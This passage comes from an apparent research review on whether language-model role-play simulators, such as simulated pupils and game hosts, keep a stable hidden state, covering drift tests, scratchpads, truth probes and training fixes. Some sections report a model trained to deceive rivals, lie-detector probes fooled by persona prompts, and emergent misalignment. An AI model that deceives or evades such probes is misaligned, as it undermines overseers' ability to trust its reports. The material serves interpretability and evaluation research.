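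Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning increases drift in simple tasks because the models overthink. Two of the three models did drift more with reasoning in the number game, but Claude drifted less in that game and more in the word game. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers removed randomness from the ordinary models' replies but couldn't for some of the reasoning versions. Judging from the percentages, each model played about 20 number games and 40 word games, and many of these share their opening turns. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

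Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100% is suspicious because it means the side answer changed after every turn of every number game. A model that picked one of the ten numbers at random would repeat its previous pick about a tenth of the time, so forgetting alone is a poor explanation. The prompt may be the cause. Under the published prompt for the number game, the model must answer with an index when it sees "this exact phrase", but the phrase is missing. The word game's prompt includes it. If Claude received the number game's prompt in that form, it may not have understood the side question, which could be settled by checking its raw answers.

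### Finding a choice or creating one

Another objection applies to all the models. The side question is added to the copy, so the model computes its answer from text that includes the question. The answer shows what the model favours once asked, which may not have been settled before. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) calls the mistake of treating such an answer as an earlier choice "deferred commitment".

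He repeated the game with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each one ten options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His software wrote that reply and the answers to the later yes/no questions, so every game had the same text up to the side question and none could record a choice by the model. When he asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten and changed from turn to turn much as Luo and colleagues had found.

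In another version, the prompt also stated that the secret choice was index 8. The models then gave that index about 99.9% of the probability, and drift fell to almost zero. So side questions can detect a stable choice when the text contains one, and the models can keep to a choice they can reread. Shkolnikov also let a model pick an option, with the pick recorded in the transcript. Later answers followed it in about 99% of cases.

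These results support Shanahan and colleagues' argument, but they change what the drift rate means. The model more likely had no fixed target to begin with, and each side question led it to produce a new one. Luo and colleagues instead describe a belief that changes during the game.

### Tests that don't ask for the secret

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, avoid asking the model to name its choice. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked about a single number, such as "Is it 7?" They ran 200 separate conversations for each of the ten numbers. If a model really picks a number *x* and answers honestly, it says yes to *i* exactly when *x* = *i*, so

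Σᵢ P(yes to *i*) = Σᵢ P(*x* = *i*) = 1

This holds even if the model picks some numbers more often than others. A model that picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the rest would say yes to 7 in 60% and to 3 in 40%, so the rates still add up to 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05. These models answered no to practically every number, whereas an honest player who had chosen one would answer yes to it. A few models came close to 1, including one version of GPT-4o with 1.09, but this was probably a coincidence, because the same model's sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. The test can therefore show that a model hasn't made a choice, but a sum of 1 doesn't show that it has.

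Huang and colleagues' second test is harder to interpret. They asked GPT-4o to secretly choose an object and then answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than an elephant. It avoided contradicting itself in only 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, the figure rose only to 27.5%. The lack of a fixed object therefore can't be the only cause of the contradictions, and the model must also have made mistakes in the comparisons.

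### Private scratchpads

Shanahan and colleagues pointed out that the model could record its object in a hidden monologue, but this helps only if the software keeps the monologue from one turn to the next. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when it doesn't. In a Hangman game in November 2025, Gemini 3 chose "GALAXY" in its hidden reasoning. When the player guessed A, the word in its new reasoning was "JUNGLE", and the model replied that there was no A. This is a single game, and some newer systems keep earlier reasoning by default, so it may not be typical today.

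Baldelli and colleagues tested scratchpads in Hangman and in an exercise where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model to reveal the secret, and in the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word or illness that fitted the answers so far. To pass, the model had to confirm the secret it had revealed and reject the alternatives. They tested four open-weight models, running 50 games for each combination of method, task and model. The scratchpad rows in the table cover three ways of editing the notes.

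| What the model can use from earlier turns | Hangman | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and notes from one of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all hidden reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A scratchpad that the model updates when it decides to | 6–92% | 10–68% |
| A scratchpad that the software has the model update every turn | 30–100% | 16–96% |

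The existing memory systems mostly stored what the two sides had said, which didn't include the secret. The scratchpads generally worked much better, particularly when using them wasn't left up to the model. In Hangman, having the model rewrite the whole scratchpad every turn worked best, scoring 76–100%. The scratchpads usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth of what the full reasoning needed.

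The lowest patient scores in the last three rows are all for Qwen3 32B, which generally tended to name the patient's illness aloud. The test also has a gap, because Baldelli and colleagues' definition of success doesn't require the revealed word to fit the letters the model has already shown. A model could read its secret correctly from the scratchpad and still have answered the earlier questions without consulting it.

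They also offer a proof that no system limited to the public conversation can keep a secret that the conversation doesn't reveal. Suppose two words, *s* and *s*′, both fit the conversation *H*, and the player asks a question *x* that has a different correct answer for each word. The system draws its reply from the same distribution π(· | *H*, *x*) in both cases, so it can't answer correctly for both words.

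The proof assumes that the secret could be either word. A system that used "planet" in every game would need no memory, and the player still couldn't deduce the word from the conversation. This exception is plausible, because GPT-OSS-120B used "planet" far more often than any other word in these games, and GPT-OSS-20B used "python" most often. But this tendency evidently didn't commit GPT-OSS-120B to one word. With only the conversation to go on, it passed 12% of the Hangman games, and it often confirmed several words in different copies of the same game.

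### Could the choice be in the activations?

None of these tests examines the model's internals. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when Claude models are told to think about a word while writing an unrelated sentence, their activations represent the word. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* found the same effect in every model it tested, the smallest with 270 million parameters. But in these experiments the prompt supplies the word and the effect lasts for one reply, so they don't show that a model can pick a word by itself and still represent it three turns later.

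*Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied a choice that the model makes itself. The researchers gave the model two documents with conflicting answers to a question and tried to predict from its activations which document it would follow. They could do this almost perfectly while Qwen was forming its answer (an AUC of 0.99), but predictions from the end of the prompt were much weaker. At least for this kind of choice, the model seems to make most of the decision while answering.

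### What a profile leaves open

A simulated pupil has an advantage over the host of a guessing game because its most important beliefs are in the prompt, which the model receives again at every turn. Raphael's subtraction procedure corresponds to Shkolnikov's "index 8". The guessing games therefore don't explain why a simulator abandons a misconception stated in its profile. They are more relevant to Do and colleagues' test, where the prompt didn't specify the cause of the wrong answer and the model may not have settled on one before the teacher commented.

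Even a detailed profile has gaps. Raphael's might not mention decimals, for example. If a teacher asks whether 0.125 or 0.3 is larger, the model has to make up an answer, and it might answer differently if asked again. Once it has replied "0.125, because it has more digits", that reply stays in the transcript and will probably influence later answers. So a teacher who thinks she has discovered Raphael's misconception about decimals may have caused it by asking.

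A developer can test for this by copying the conversation, as Baldelli and colleagues did, and asking a different question in each copy:

| How the pupil compares decimals | 0.3 or 0.45? | 0.125 or 0.3? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Longer decimals are larger | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| Shorter decimals are larger | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| None of these | 0.3 | 0.125 |

Suppose that over many copies the model answers 0.3 to the first question 30% of the time and 0.125 to the second 60% of the time. The copies share only their starting text, so if the developer pairs them at random, 0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of pairs will fall in the last row. If the pupil had a settled way of comparing decimals, that row would be empty apart from slips. Before the lesson, the developer can have the model write Raphael's view of decimals in a private note and give every copy the same note. The row should then be nearly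 empty. If it isn't, the model isn't using the note.

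## What the model represents as true while it plays a role

If a private note records what a simulated pupil believes about decimals, researchers can easily inspect it. Without a note, the belief can affect the next reply only through the activations that the model computes from the prompt and transcript. Researchers can examine these activations with a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to distinguish statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

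### Training and reading a truth probe

The researcher gives the model many simple statements, half of them true and half false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany". A model processes text in a stack of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.3 70B, and the researcher records the activations of one layer at the last token of each statement. If *h* is that list of numbers, training finds weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the score

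*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

high for true statements and low for false ones. The researcher can then use the probe to score new statements.

When the subtracting pupil moves from 134 to 126 after "try again", the transcript doesn't show whether the model had treated 134 as correct until then, or as a wrong answer it was supposed to give. A probe could help distinguish the two by scoring "264 - 138 = 134" before and after the teacher's comment, without waiting for the pupil to answer.

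A low score wouldn't necessarily mean the simulation is bad, though, since a teacher can also play the pupil while knowing that 134 is wrong.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes on models playing ten historical people, such as Charles Darwin, and five general types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, another model wrote 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would have agreed that an invisible substance called the aether transmits light. Both kinds of statement are false, so if the model took on Darwin's beliefs, only the statements he would have believed should start to register as true on the probes.

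The researchers induced the personas in four ways:

- A prompt described the person's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave biographical facts without naming the person.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 replies in character.
- Character training taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the person's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

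For comparison, they also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

Prompting was enough to make the model play the role. Prompted models answered in character 100% of the time when asked about details such as their names and birthplaces, and fine-tuned models did so 98.4% of the time. With 32 biographical facts, the rate was only 50.4%.

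To measure what the model treated as true, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The "lift" is the change in this score. They also borrowed two behavioural tests from *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of false facts implanted in models. In the first, the transcript already contains the false claim in the persona's voice, and the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

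| Training | Lift | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on replies in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Personas that existed only in a prompt defended their beliefs even less often than the fine-tuned ones. The last row isn't directly comparable, because its claims are unrelated to historical science. The increase there comes from false statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them.

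The fine-tuned personas defended true statements 64.9% of the time and falsehoods that the person would have rejected only 0.5% of the time. A model can give up a claim without leaving the role. Darwin's prompt described him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, and models often retracted a claim while still talking like the character. But modesty alone can't explain why they gave up false claims so much more readily than true ones. The model's own knowledge evidently influenced which claims the character defended, much as it did when Do and colleagues' simulated pupils re-solved problems.

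The probe's scores partly predicted which claims survived the challenge. In the fine-tuned personas, claims scoring one standard deviation below average survived about 7% of the time, and those scoring one standard deviation above average survived about 27% of the time. The correlation is weak (0.21), so a developer couldn't use the score to predict whether a persona will keep a particular belief.

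The figure for character training is less certain than it appears in the table. Sturgeon and colleagues describe 0.12 in one place as the lift, and in another as the difference in lift between believed and rejected falsehoods at layer 30. At layer 56, where their probe works better, this difference is 0.04 with the original probe, 0.39 with the original probe recalibrated on the new model, and 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model. Character training probably shifts what the model represents as true, but the measured size of the shift depends heavily on the method.

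### The smaller effect of a prompt

A persona prompt doesn't leave the activations untouched. It lowers the scores of all kinds of statements, including true ones, but it lowers those of the believed falsehoods least. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference a protection gap:

gap = change for believed falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

At layer 30, for example, the prompt lowered the scores of believed falsehoods by 0.91 and of rejected ones by 1.88, a gap of 0.97. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 and was positive for all 15 personas. These are raw scores, so the 0.86 isn't comparable with the 0.05 lift from fine-tuning. On the scale from 0 to 1, the gap in the smaller Qwen3 8B was only 0.03 and was positive for nine of the 15 personas.

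The gap may also have little to do with the particular person. When the researchers gave Llama facts instead of a prompt, the gap was 0.88 with facts about the right person, 0.67 with facts about other historical people and 0.33 with encyclopedia facts. About three quarters of the effect therefore appeared with the wrong biographies. In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap. These Llama figures deserve little weight, because they seem to come from layer 30, where the probe couldn't separate true statements from false ones in chat format. The probe did separate them at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92.

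Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a second classifier, whose results may matter more for simulated pupils, to separate falsehoods the person would have believed from those the person would have rejected. This classifier was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction in the activations was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine of -0.003). A model could therefore represent what Darwin accepts separately from what is true. But the classifier may only have learned that abandoned theories sound different from invented falsehoods.

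### Representations that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a much larger effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked yes/no questions, inserted each possible answer as the model's reply, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ(*q*, *a*⁺) is the probe's score for the right answer to question *q* and φ(*q*, *a*⁻) its score for the wrong one, the margin score is

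margin = Σ [φ(*q*, *a*⁺) − φ(*q*, *a*⁻)]

For example, if the question is "Is 264 - 138 equal to 134?" and the probe scores "No" at 2 and "Yes" at -1 before a lesson, the question contributes 3 to the margin. If "No" scores -0.5 and "Yes" scores 1.5 after the lesson, it contributes -2. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scored the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. Because the margin is a sum, it grows with the number of questions, so only margins for the same set of questions are comparable.

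Lampinen and colleagues trained their first probe on questions with no preceding conversation. They then added a short exchange in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model answers two questions wrongly. The margin for basic science questions turned negative. Gemma's knowledge of science would not have changed in three turns, so the probe must have been tracking something closer to the answer that the situation called for. They therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling every answer by whether it was true. A probe that tracked only the expected answer would get the opposite-day examples wrong.

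Even the new probe reversed in longer conversations. In one of them, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras, supposed centres of energy in the body, and ends up describing itself as a god. Both times, the margin turned negative for questions about the topic and stayed roughly the same for general facts. The model's answers changed in the same way:

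| Questions | Right answers without a conversation | Right answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (either conversation) | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The percentages suggest small sets of questions, perhaps 22 on consciousness and 9 or 18 on chakras. The chakra conversation is better evidence because people disagree about the right answers to questions about a model's consciousness.

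Further experiments suggest that the role the model plays matters more than the subject. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the representations changed depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed them very little, and one about a conscious language model changed them less than the conversation had. After the chakra conversation, a final exchange in which the model criticised its own claims partly restored the margin, but not to above zero. Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as ones in which Gemma wrote its own replies.

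Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the role the model is currently playing and don't reflect a deeper change in its knowledge. That would mean a simulated pupil could represent 134 as right during one reply and wrong during the next, if the transcript moved it into another role.

### Belief or expected answer

The opposite-day result illustrates a general objection to reading beliefs from activations. In most training examples, the true answer is also the one an honest assistant would give, so a probe may learn to detect either what is true or what such an assistant would say.

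Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a game. A model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same. With rivals, they are always opposites. For any probe trained only on conversations with allies, the two scores on conversations with rivals must therefore satisfy

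AUC for the truth + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1

In a Gemma model that had learned to deceive rivals, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the truth, an almost perfect reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The model still represented the truth, and the low score alone couldn't have shown otherwise. But the game states the bit in the prompt, so the successful probe may have detected a stored copy of it. The same problem arises with a simulated pupil, because its misconception is usually stated in the profile.

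von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on role-play directly. Their three models played 15 personas who deny facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. After the same persona prompt, they inserted either the persona's false answer or the true answer that the ordinary assistant had given, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, one existing probe then fell from an AUC of 0.90 to 0.33.

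They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obedience. A user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two replies are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but formatted as requested. All but one of the existing probes tended to rate the obedient falsehood as more truthful. One probe, trained on plain true and false statements outside any chat, much like Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, scored 0.07 on this test and 0.61 on the personas. Sturgeon and colleagues used more varied statements and chose their layer differently, so their probe may do better, but this result is a serious reason for caution.

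The researchers trained their own probe with an extra kind of example, in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on the personas and 1.00 on the test with brackets. So while the model plays a flat-earther, it still represents what the ordinary assistant takes to be true, at least in a single exchange.

A probe that reliably detects truth may not have found a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use is the hardest to establish with a probe, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its replies. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, offer some evidence that truth directions play a part when a model draws inferences from its context, but they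 also found that irrelevant context often changed the probe scores. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), directions specific to one domain influence behaviour more than a general truth direction does. A general probe might therefore detect that 134 is wrong while something else causes the pupil to say it.

### Why the two results differ

Sturgeon and colleagues found that false beliefs barely changed when a model took on a persona. Lampinen and colleagues found complete reversals, but the two groups' experiments differ in almost every respect.

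| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A historical person | An assistant that claims to be conscious or divine |
| What comes before the claim | A persona prompt or short biographical facts | A conversation about the same topic |
| Form of the claim | A statement in the user's turn | A yes/no answer in the model's turn |
| Where they read the activations | The statement's last token | The word "Yes" or "No" |
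| Training of the probe | Plain statements outside a chat | Questions in a chat, with and without opposite day |
| Main model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B |

Some of these differences are unlikely to be the cause. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they put the statement in the model's own turn. The choice of model doesn't explain much either, because von Klinski and colleagues tested both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and their probe kept an AUC of at least 0.90 under persona prompts in every model. Their probe and Lampinen and colleagues' were both trained on examples in which the expected answer was false, yet only Lampinen and colleagues' probe gave reversed readings.

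The most plausible remaining explanation is the conversation itself. Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals only for claims related to what the model had been discussing, not for general facts. A prompt that introduces Darwin as a Victorian naturalist contains no argument for the aether, so claims about the aether may have behaved like those general facts. If so, the two findings are compatible, and a role would change how the model represents a claim once the character has asserted it for several turns. But uncertain claims may also be easier to change, and the model was less sure of the topics that reversed, since it got more than a fifth of the chakra questions wrong before the conversation began.

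One experiment could decide between these explanations. The model would play Darwin in three conditions: with only a prompt, after ten turns in which he defends the aether, and after ten turns about barnacles. In each condition, researchers would use both teams' probes on the same activations to score the same claims about the aether, both as statements and as yes/no answers. If the scores reversed only after the turns about the aether, in both formats and with both probes, the cause would be the conversation. If they reversed with only one probe, the cause would be how that probe was trained. Adding a second set of claims, to which the model assigns less certainty, would show whether certainty matters too.

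### Which conversations pull a model out of character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift in activations without asking what the model takes to be true. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. The axis is the difference between the ordinary assistant and the average role:

axis = mean activations as assistant − mean activations in other roles

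A reply's position along this axis shows how much the model resembles its usual self. The researchers then held 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long, with another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant when helping with code or writing, but moved steadily away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models and with three different models playing the user.

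The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues infer that the position depends mostly on what the user has just said. This fits how representations swung back and forth in the argument about consciousness, although the user's messages also responded to the model's earlier replies.

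A simulated pupil may be at risk of drifting the opposite way, towards the assistant. In Lu and colleagues' conversations, the messages that kept models close to the assistant were technical questions, how-to questions and requests for small, well-defined tasks. A teacher who says "Now try 264 - 138" is setting such a task. Maths lessons might therefore pull a simulated pupil back towards a competent assistant more strongly than a chat about the weekend would. This is only a guess, because those conversations involved no persona prompt and no tutoring. Their axis also can't be used to distinguish one role from another, since a model that switched from playing Raphael to playing a pirate could stay equally far from the assistant.

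### Probing a pupil during a lesson

Nobody seems to have published a study that probes a simulated learner from turn to turn during tutoring. In the closest work, the model reads questions without playing a role. Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, trained probes on six small models to identify which of 23 misconceptions lay behind a wrong answer to an Eedi question. The probes were right 41–47% of the time on topics absent from their training data, compared with 9.6% for always naming the most common misconception.

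The probes were almost as accurate, at 40–45%, when the models were given only the question, without a wrong answer. The probes may therefore mainly detect which mistakes are likely on a question. To be useful for simulated pupils, a probe must distinguish between different mistakes on the same problem. On 264 - 138, for example, one pupil may subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, while another borrows but forgets to reduce the next column.

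In *Not One Belief* (2026), researchers trained a probe on the first turn of a question-and-answer dialogue and kept it fixed after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept. Keeping the probe fixed matters because retraining alone can create differences. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a retrained probe had an AUC of 0.08 and a fixed probe had an AUC of 0.99 on the same trials.

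For the subtracting pupil, researchers would need two fixed probes, one for what is true and one for what the pupil accepts. They could train them on many simulated pupils with different misconceptions, including some with none, so that the true answer and the pupil's answer often differ. After each of the teacher's messages, and before the pupil replies, they would score 134 and 126 as answers to 264 - 138. The truth probe could favour 126 throughout. The other probe should depend on the kind of pupil:

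| The teacher's latest message | Stable pupil accepts | Pupil that re-solves accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for neat handwriting | 134 | 134 |
| "Line up the columns more carefully" | 134 | 126 |
| An explanation of borrowing | 126 | 126 |

The last row also helps check whether a probe that seems to succeed is only detecting the profile's description. The profile still describes the faulty method after the explanation, so if the probe continues to favour 134 while the pupil borrows correctly, it is probably detecting that description. To test whether the representation causes the reply, the researchers could copy activations from a version of the lesson in which the pupil has understood borrowing into one in which it hasn't, and see whether the answer changes from 134 to 126.

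## Training and designing simulators to hold a state

A probe can only find a state that the simulator already has, but developers can try to give it one by changing the text it receives, training its weights or keeping a record outside the model. These remedies usually improve a score, which may mean that the simulated pupil now holds a belief or only that it has learned to score well. Each remedy therefore needs to be checked with a test that wasn't used to build it.

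### Reminding the model of its persona

The easiest remedy is to repeat the persona during the conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* compared several ways to do this. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half of them from the student. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated how strongly the latest messages showed ADHD symptoms, using an 18-item questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

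Some students received the full persona description again, and others received a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. The software sent these reminders either on a fixed schedule or when a student's rating had moved more than about four points from the first rating. In another condition, a monitor model compared the latest ratings with the first ones, item by item, and wrote an instruction for the student's next reply. Each row of the table covers 200 conversations, and the last column shows how much more slowly the rating fell once reminders could take effect.

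| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear advantage over giving reminders on a fixed schedule. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than the short reminder, and the specific instruction worked much better than either. The 87% figure excludes the early decline, before any reminder was given. Over the whole conversation, the rating fell by 7.7 points with specific instructions and by 19.9 points without reminders, so the decline was 61% smaller with specific instructions.

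The test also unfairly favored the monitor, because the same 18 items guided its instructions and measured the result. It could have succeeded by making the student mention whichever symptoms had faded. Some of the fading may have been natural, since someone who has just told a friend about losing their homework has little reason to say it again. Human observers who didn't know the questionnaire could judge whether the student still seemed like the same person.

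The effect of the fixed reminders was also brief. The software showed each one for a single reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about five points between checkpoints without a reminder and changed by less than one point when there was one. The early decline somewhat exaggerates this contrast. The reminders seem to have supported the persona externally without changing what the model retained from one reply to the next.

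Repeating the original profile of a simulated pupil with a misconception could undo what the pupil has learned. If the teacher has just explained borrowing, a reminder to subtract the smaller digit from the larger would bring the mistake back. The reminder has to state what the pupil believes now, so the system has to track the pupil's beliefs as they change.

### Labelling the transcript

The relabelled transcript that Luo and Laban tested leaves the prompt alone and changes only the labels φ, depending on who speaks next. For a lesson, they would be:

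φ_pupil(pupil) = self, φ_pupil(teacher) = partner

φ_teacher(teacher) = self, φ_teacher(pupil) = partner

The words and their order stay the same, but the simulated pupil now receives "134" as its own statement and "line up the columns" as someone else's.

With an ordinary transcript, people found echoing in 9–82% of conversations, depending on which models were talking. They found none in the relabelled conversations, though an LLM judge still flagged 3–24% of them. Relabelling had a less consistent effect on drift. When DeepSeek played both sides, the answers about motivation did not reliably improve.

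This remedy involves no training, so the model can't have learned to satisfy the measure. But it addresses only confusion about who said what. A simulated pupil that knows 134 was its own answer can still re-solve the problem when the teacher objects. Giving Do and colleagues' three kinds of feedback late in a lesson, with and without the new labels, would show whether the labels help the pupil keep its beliefs as well as its identity.

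### Training for selective revision

Do and colleagues tried to train the missing behaviour into Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. GPT-4o-mini wrote three replies for each problem and kind of feedback. The pupil had to change its answer and engage with the explanation if the feedback was targeted, but defend its answer, repeat it or express confusion if the feedback was misaligned or generic. GPT-4o-mini then checked the replies and rejected 0.2% for Malrule and 14.6% for Eedi, leaving 7,096 and 6,038 examples.

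The pupil in these examples is unusually predictable. It always understands a relevant explanation and never moves from 63 to another wrong answer such as 60, although repair theory predicts that some children would.

The researchers then continued from the fine-tuned model in two alternative ways. One used preference pairs, which teach a model to make a good reply more likely than a bad one. The bad replies came from the fine-tuned model's own failures. The other was a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes four replies to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward depends on the feedback:

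| Feedback | Reward for a flip | Reward for no flip |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1 | -1 |
| Misaligned or generic | -½ | ½ |

After targeted feedback, the expected reward is F_T − (1 − F_T) = 2F_T − 1. After misaligned feedback, it is −½F_M + ½(1 − F_M) = ½ − F_M, and in the same way it is ½ − F_G after generic feedback. If each kind makes up a third of the training examples, the overall expectation is

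E[*r*] = ⅓(2F_T − 1) + ⅓(½ − F_M) + ⅓(½ − F_G)

= ⅔F_T − ⅓F_M − ⅓F_G

= ⅔ [F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2]

= ⅔ SFS

The constants cancel, so a pupil who always flips and one who never flips both have an expected reward of 0. This balance depends on the three kinds of feedback being equally common. If half of the examples had targeted feedback and a quarter had each of the other kinds, the expected reward would be 0.25 for always flipping and -0.25 for never flipping, so training would favour a pupil who gives in.

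Even with equal thirds, training may not follow SFS exactly. Standard GRPO divides the rewards for each group of four replies by their standard deviation. Because all four replies answer the same feedback, this removes the difference between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, so each kind of irrelevant flip would count as much as a relevant one.

The fine-tuning stage also matters for GRPO, because the model learns nothing from a group of four replies that all flip and so get equal rewards. A model that flips 94% of the time would produce such a group about 78% of the time (0.94⁴).

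### What the training achieved

Fine-tuning produced the largest gains. The starting scores here are for the reflective prompt, and the last column is the sum of the two columns before it.

| Model | Problems | SFS before | Gain | Approximate SFS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Malrule | 0.01 | 0.555 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B | Eedi | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Malrule | 0.14 | 0.447 | 0.59 |
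| Llama 3.1 8B | Eedi | 0.08 | 0.090 | 0.17 |

Preference pairs generally added little. Reinforcement learning did better, increasing relevant flips in three of the four settings without increasing flips after misaligned feedback. With Llama on the Eedi problems, it increased both. SFS can still improve when this happens. If F_T rises by 0.20 and F_M by 0.10, SFS rises by 0.15, although the pupil has become easier to persuade with a wrong diagnosis. Do and colleagues suggest that the Eedi misconceptions are too similar for a weaker model to tell apart, which is plausible because both belong to the same question.

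Llama's low score on Eedi after fine-tuning also doesn't show which of two faults caused it. If the pupil still flipped after 65% of targeted comments, as it did before training, its other two flip rates must have averaged 48%. If those two rates were much lower, the pupil must have stopped learning from many good explanations.

Models trained on one set of problems also improved substantially on the other. This is good evidence that they hadn't just memorised problems, since one set comes from programmed procedures and the other from real multiple-choice questions. But both sets use the same conversation template, the same model to write the specific comments, and the same two-sentence generic comment. A model could therefore improve on both by learning to keep its answer whenever it reads "Can you try again?"

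Such a shortcut could account for much of the gain. Do and colleagues left generic feedback out of the preference pairs because fine-tuning had already brought its flip rates near their best. Suppose F_G was 0 for Qwen on Malrule. If F_T had stayed at 0.94, an SFS of 0.565 would imply F_M = 0.75, so relevance would contribute only 0.19. If F_T had fallen to 0.80, F_M would be 0.47 and relevance would contribute 0.33. Rewording the generic comment ("Have another look at that one") would show how much of the gain depends on the familiar sentences.

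Even a model with a high score on new wording may not hold a belief. It can base its reply on whether the teacher's comment matches the wrong answer, without carrying anything from one turn to the next. New problems can test for this. The trained pupil should still answer 264 - 138 with 134 after "have another look" and ten turns about something else, but should get 325 - 74 right after a good explanation.

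Misconception training complements training in selective revision. The models that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained applied a faulty procedure to new problems, but nobody objected to their answers. A developer could train a model first on the faulty procedure and then on selective revision, and test it on misconceptions left out of the second stage.

### Rewarding agreement with the persona

Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama 8B to agree with its persona, rewarding each reply for its prompt-to-line consistency. They compared this with fine-tuning alone and with KTO, a method that learns from replies labelled good or bad. The table gives the prompt-to-line scores.

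| Simulated person | Original | Fine-tuning | KTO | Reinforcement learning | Gain over original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 | 58.5% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 | 20.6% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 | 37.6% |

Reinforcement learning mattered for students and patients, but for chat partners ordinary fine-tuning did just as well.

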